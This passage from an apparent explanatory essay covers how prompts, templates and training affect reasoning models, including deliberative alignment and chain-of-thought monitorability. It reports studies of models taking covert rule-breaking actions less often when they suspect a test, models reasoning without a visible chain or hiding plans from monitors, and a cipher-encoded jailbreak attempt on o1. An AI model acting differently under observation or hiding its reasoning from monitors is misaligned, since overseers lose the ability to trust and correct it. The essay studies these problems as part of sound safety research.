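The scores for models given only the question are suspiciously low. DeepSeek reports 72.6% on AIME 2024 for the same 32B model, nearly 30 points above the best result here. Ge and colleagues found that many solutions to MATH problems contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking when the models were given only the question. On AIME, the 32B model averaged 414 reflections per problem, such as "Wait, ...". The models often seem to have either skipped their reasoning or got stuck in it.

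Worked examples cut those 414 reflections to fewer than three. Ge and colleagues think the models had overfitted to words associated with self-checking, since the 8B model paid special attention to words such as "Wait" and the model it was built on didn't. The sampling settings may also have contributed, since the usage notes for *DeepSeek-R1* recommend a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition. These results show that a prompt can help a small model that is reasoning badly, but they are weaker evidence that a well-configured reasoning model needs one.

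DeepSeek's researchers had warned against giving R1 worked examples: "Few-shot prompting consistently degrades performance" (quoted in tnn1t1s's blog post *Few-Shot Prompting*). This may be compatible with what Ge and colleagues found, because they didn't test the full R1. With worked examples in the prompt, the distilled models' correct solutions to MATH problems clustered around 100 tokens, probably because the models copied the examples' style. Shorter solutions would help a model stuck in a loop, but they could hurt one that makes good use of thousands of tokens. A single example worked better than several for every model and test.

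DeepSeek's usage notes for R1 still advise users to include "Please reason step by step" in maths prompts and to avoid a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). For other models, a reasoning-effort setting has largely replaced the phrase. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for example, came in three sizes, each with about five or six levels of reasoning effort, according to *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

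### Templates

A template is fixed text that the training software puts around every question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's template describes a conversation in which an assistant first thinks about the reasoning process and then gives the answer, with markers around each part. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the researchers left out advice on how to reason because they wanted to see what the model would develop by itself. But R1-Zero still received an instruction to reason at every step of training, and a reward for following the format, so its success can't show that reinforcement learning produces reasoning without instruction.

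A base model has learned only to predict text, so without a template it may follow the desk problem with a second problem about desks instead of solving the first. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested this on six base models with 500 MATH questions. A judge model classified each response by whether it attempted to answer the question, regardless of quality. The Llama and DeepSeek models attempted answers more often with R1-Zero's template than without one. The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, attempting every question.

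They also measured the accuracy of two Qwen2.5-Math models before any reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over five maths tests.

| Prompt | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen's template, which asks for step-by-step reasoning | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

These models reasoned best without an instruction, even before anyone had rewarded them for reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained them on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, the models had already gone through something like fine-tuning on solutions, and a bare question was the prompt most like their training data.

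This makes it harder to tell how much reinforcement learning adds. Suppose a researcher trains the 7B model with R1-Zero's template and its average score rises from zero to 40%. Removing the template would have produced almost all of that gain without training. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that a mismatched template can destroy a model's reasoning ability, which reinforcement learning then rebuilds. Many of the experiments on answer and step rewards used Qwen2.5-Math models, so their untrained baselines may be unreliable. Comparisons between two rewards are more reliable if both runs used the same template.

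DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, had the lowest rate of answering without a template, so it probably hadn't seen much question-and-answer text in that form. With R1-Zero's template, it already wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that solutions with more self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

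### Rules that the model has learned

Developers can also train a model to recall detailed rules that the prompt leaves out. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for safety policies in its o-series reasoning models:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It puts the relevant policy text in the system prompt and has a model respond to safety-related requests. The model's chains refer to the policy. A grader that also has the policy filters the responses.
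3. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining text. Because the chains still discuss the policy, the model learns both what it contains and how to apply it.
4. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to use its chain more effectively, with the same grader supplying a reward.

The grader has the policy text, but the model must recall it from training. According to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, the grader scores the model's responses against the policy. OpenAI's technical paper on the method says the grader doesn't see the model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, because rewarding its content might encourage deceptive chains.

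OpenAI calls this a combination of process and outcome supervision. The process part is the fine-tuning, in which the model imitates whole chains of thought and nobody scores the individual steps. One of the models in Uesato and colleagues' experiment imitated human solutions in the same way.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks o1 how to take untraceable payments for an adult website. The user writes the request in a simple letter-substitution code and tells o1 not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, identifies the attempt to trick it, and recalls the policy on helping people evade the law. It then refuses.

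OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at resisting attempts to extract harmful answers and at answering harmless requests that sounded dangerous. But o1 also reasoned at length and the other models didn't, so the comparison can't show how much of its advantage came from learning the policy and how much from the longer reasoning.

Schoen and colleagues later tested the method on behaviour that is harder to detect. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they taught models a policy against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' chains of thought often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and covert actions were less common in those cases. The improvement in real use could therefore be smaller.

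OpenAI has since said that its main reasoning models now learn its safety policies this way. It has also released gpt-oss-safeguard, a content classifier that reads a developer's policy in the prompt. Putting the policy in the prompt suits rules that vary between customers or change often, since editing a prompt is much easier than retraining a model.

### Instructions about the chain itself

Training models to reason can make them worse at following other instructions. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MathIF to test whether models follow instructions while solving maths problems. Models that reasoned better often complied less. Fine-tuning on long chains of thought and reinforcement learning for reasoning both tended to reduce compliance, especially when the outputs were long. Simple remedies restored some compliance but made the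 models reason less well.

This is roughly what one would expect from a reward that checks only the answer. If a user asks for a two-sentence solution to the desk problem and the model writes ten sentences, a final answer of 7 still earns full reward. Long chains may also distract the model from the request. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) tested 15 models and found that prompting them for a chain of thought could make them follow instructions less well, and that they paid less attention to the user's constraints when they wrote one. One of its more effective remedies used a classifier to decide when the model should reason.

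Models are particularly bad at following instructions about their chain of thought. *ReasonIF* (2025) tests six types of instruction, including ones about the language, format and length of the reasoning. Even the best of the open models, such as GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, followed the instruction in fewer than 25% of its chains. Compliance fell further on harder problems.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported even lower rates in March 2026. Researchers combined questions from five existing benchmarks with instructions such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a word relevant to the problem, creating more than 13,000 tasks. Compliance ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 reasoning models. The models often wrote in the chain that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

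The title calls this good because low compliance makes monitoring more trustworthy. A model that can't keep a single word out of its chain of thought when a user asks probably can't keep a harmful plan out of it. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their compliance only slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would increase this control, but the gains transferred poorly to new types of instruction.

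OpenAI acknowledges that the inference has limits. Writing in lowercase is an artificial task, and a model might be better at hiding something that serves a goal of its own. Experiments with penalties on the chain of thought have shown that training can also make the chain less informative without giving the model general control over it.

The effect of reinforcement learning on this control is unclear. In the March study, larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. Control also fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on maths in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's November 2026 finding that reinforcement learning can increase control. Different training data may explain the discrepancy, since maths rewards don't reinforce following instructions about style, while a broader mixture of tasks might. Cheng points out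 that even weaker Gemini models control their chains better than OpenAI's models, which also suggests that the details of training matter.

### Reasoning without a chain

A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down has less need for an instruction to reason. OpenAI's November study links this ability to perplexity, a measure of how well a base model predicts text. For $N$ tokens of text, perplexity is

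$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big)$$

OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity became better at reasoning without a chain of thought. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the correct next tokens a higher probability. For example, a model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to 1/2 lowers the perplexity to 2.

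This is awkward for developers who rely on reading chains of thought, because pretraining directly aims to lower perplexity. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that all the leading developers should publish how the two are related in their own models. OpenAI cautions that reasoning without a chain and control over the chain are imperfect proxies for monitorability. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

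Asking such a model for its steps could still give a pupil a useful explanation, but a monitor might learn little from it.

### The missing test of step rewards

None of these studies isolates the effect of step rewards. Most of the open models learned from answer rewards or from other models' chains of thought, and the training of the closed ones is largely secret. To test the effect directly, researchers could train two copies of the same base model on the same questions, one with answer rewards and one with step rewards. They could then compare the copies with and without a request to reason, and check how well each followed instructions about its chain of thought.

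It isn't clear whether step rewards would make models write out their reasoning more reliably. They might, because a process reward model (PRM) needs written steps to score, whereas answer rewards let the chain of thought shrink to almost nothing on some of the puzzles in Yu et al. But some of the models that Cheng et al. and Tiwari et al. trained on PRM scores alone stopped writing solutions altogether.

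Step rewards could also make models less likely to change how they write their reasoning when asked. A PRM trained on ordinary English solutions may give lower scores to correct reasoning in French or in lowercase, even when the user requested it. Training would then discourage the model from following the instruction, whereas rewarding only the final answer would not.
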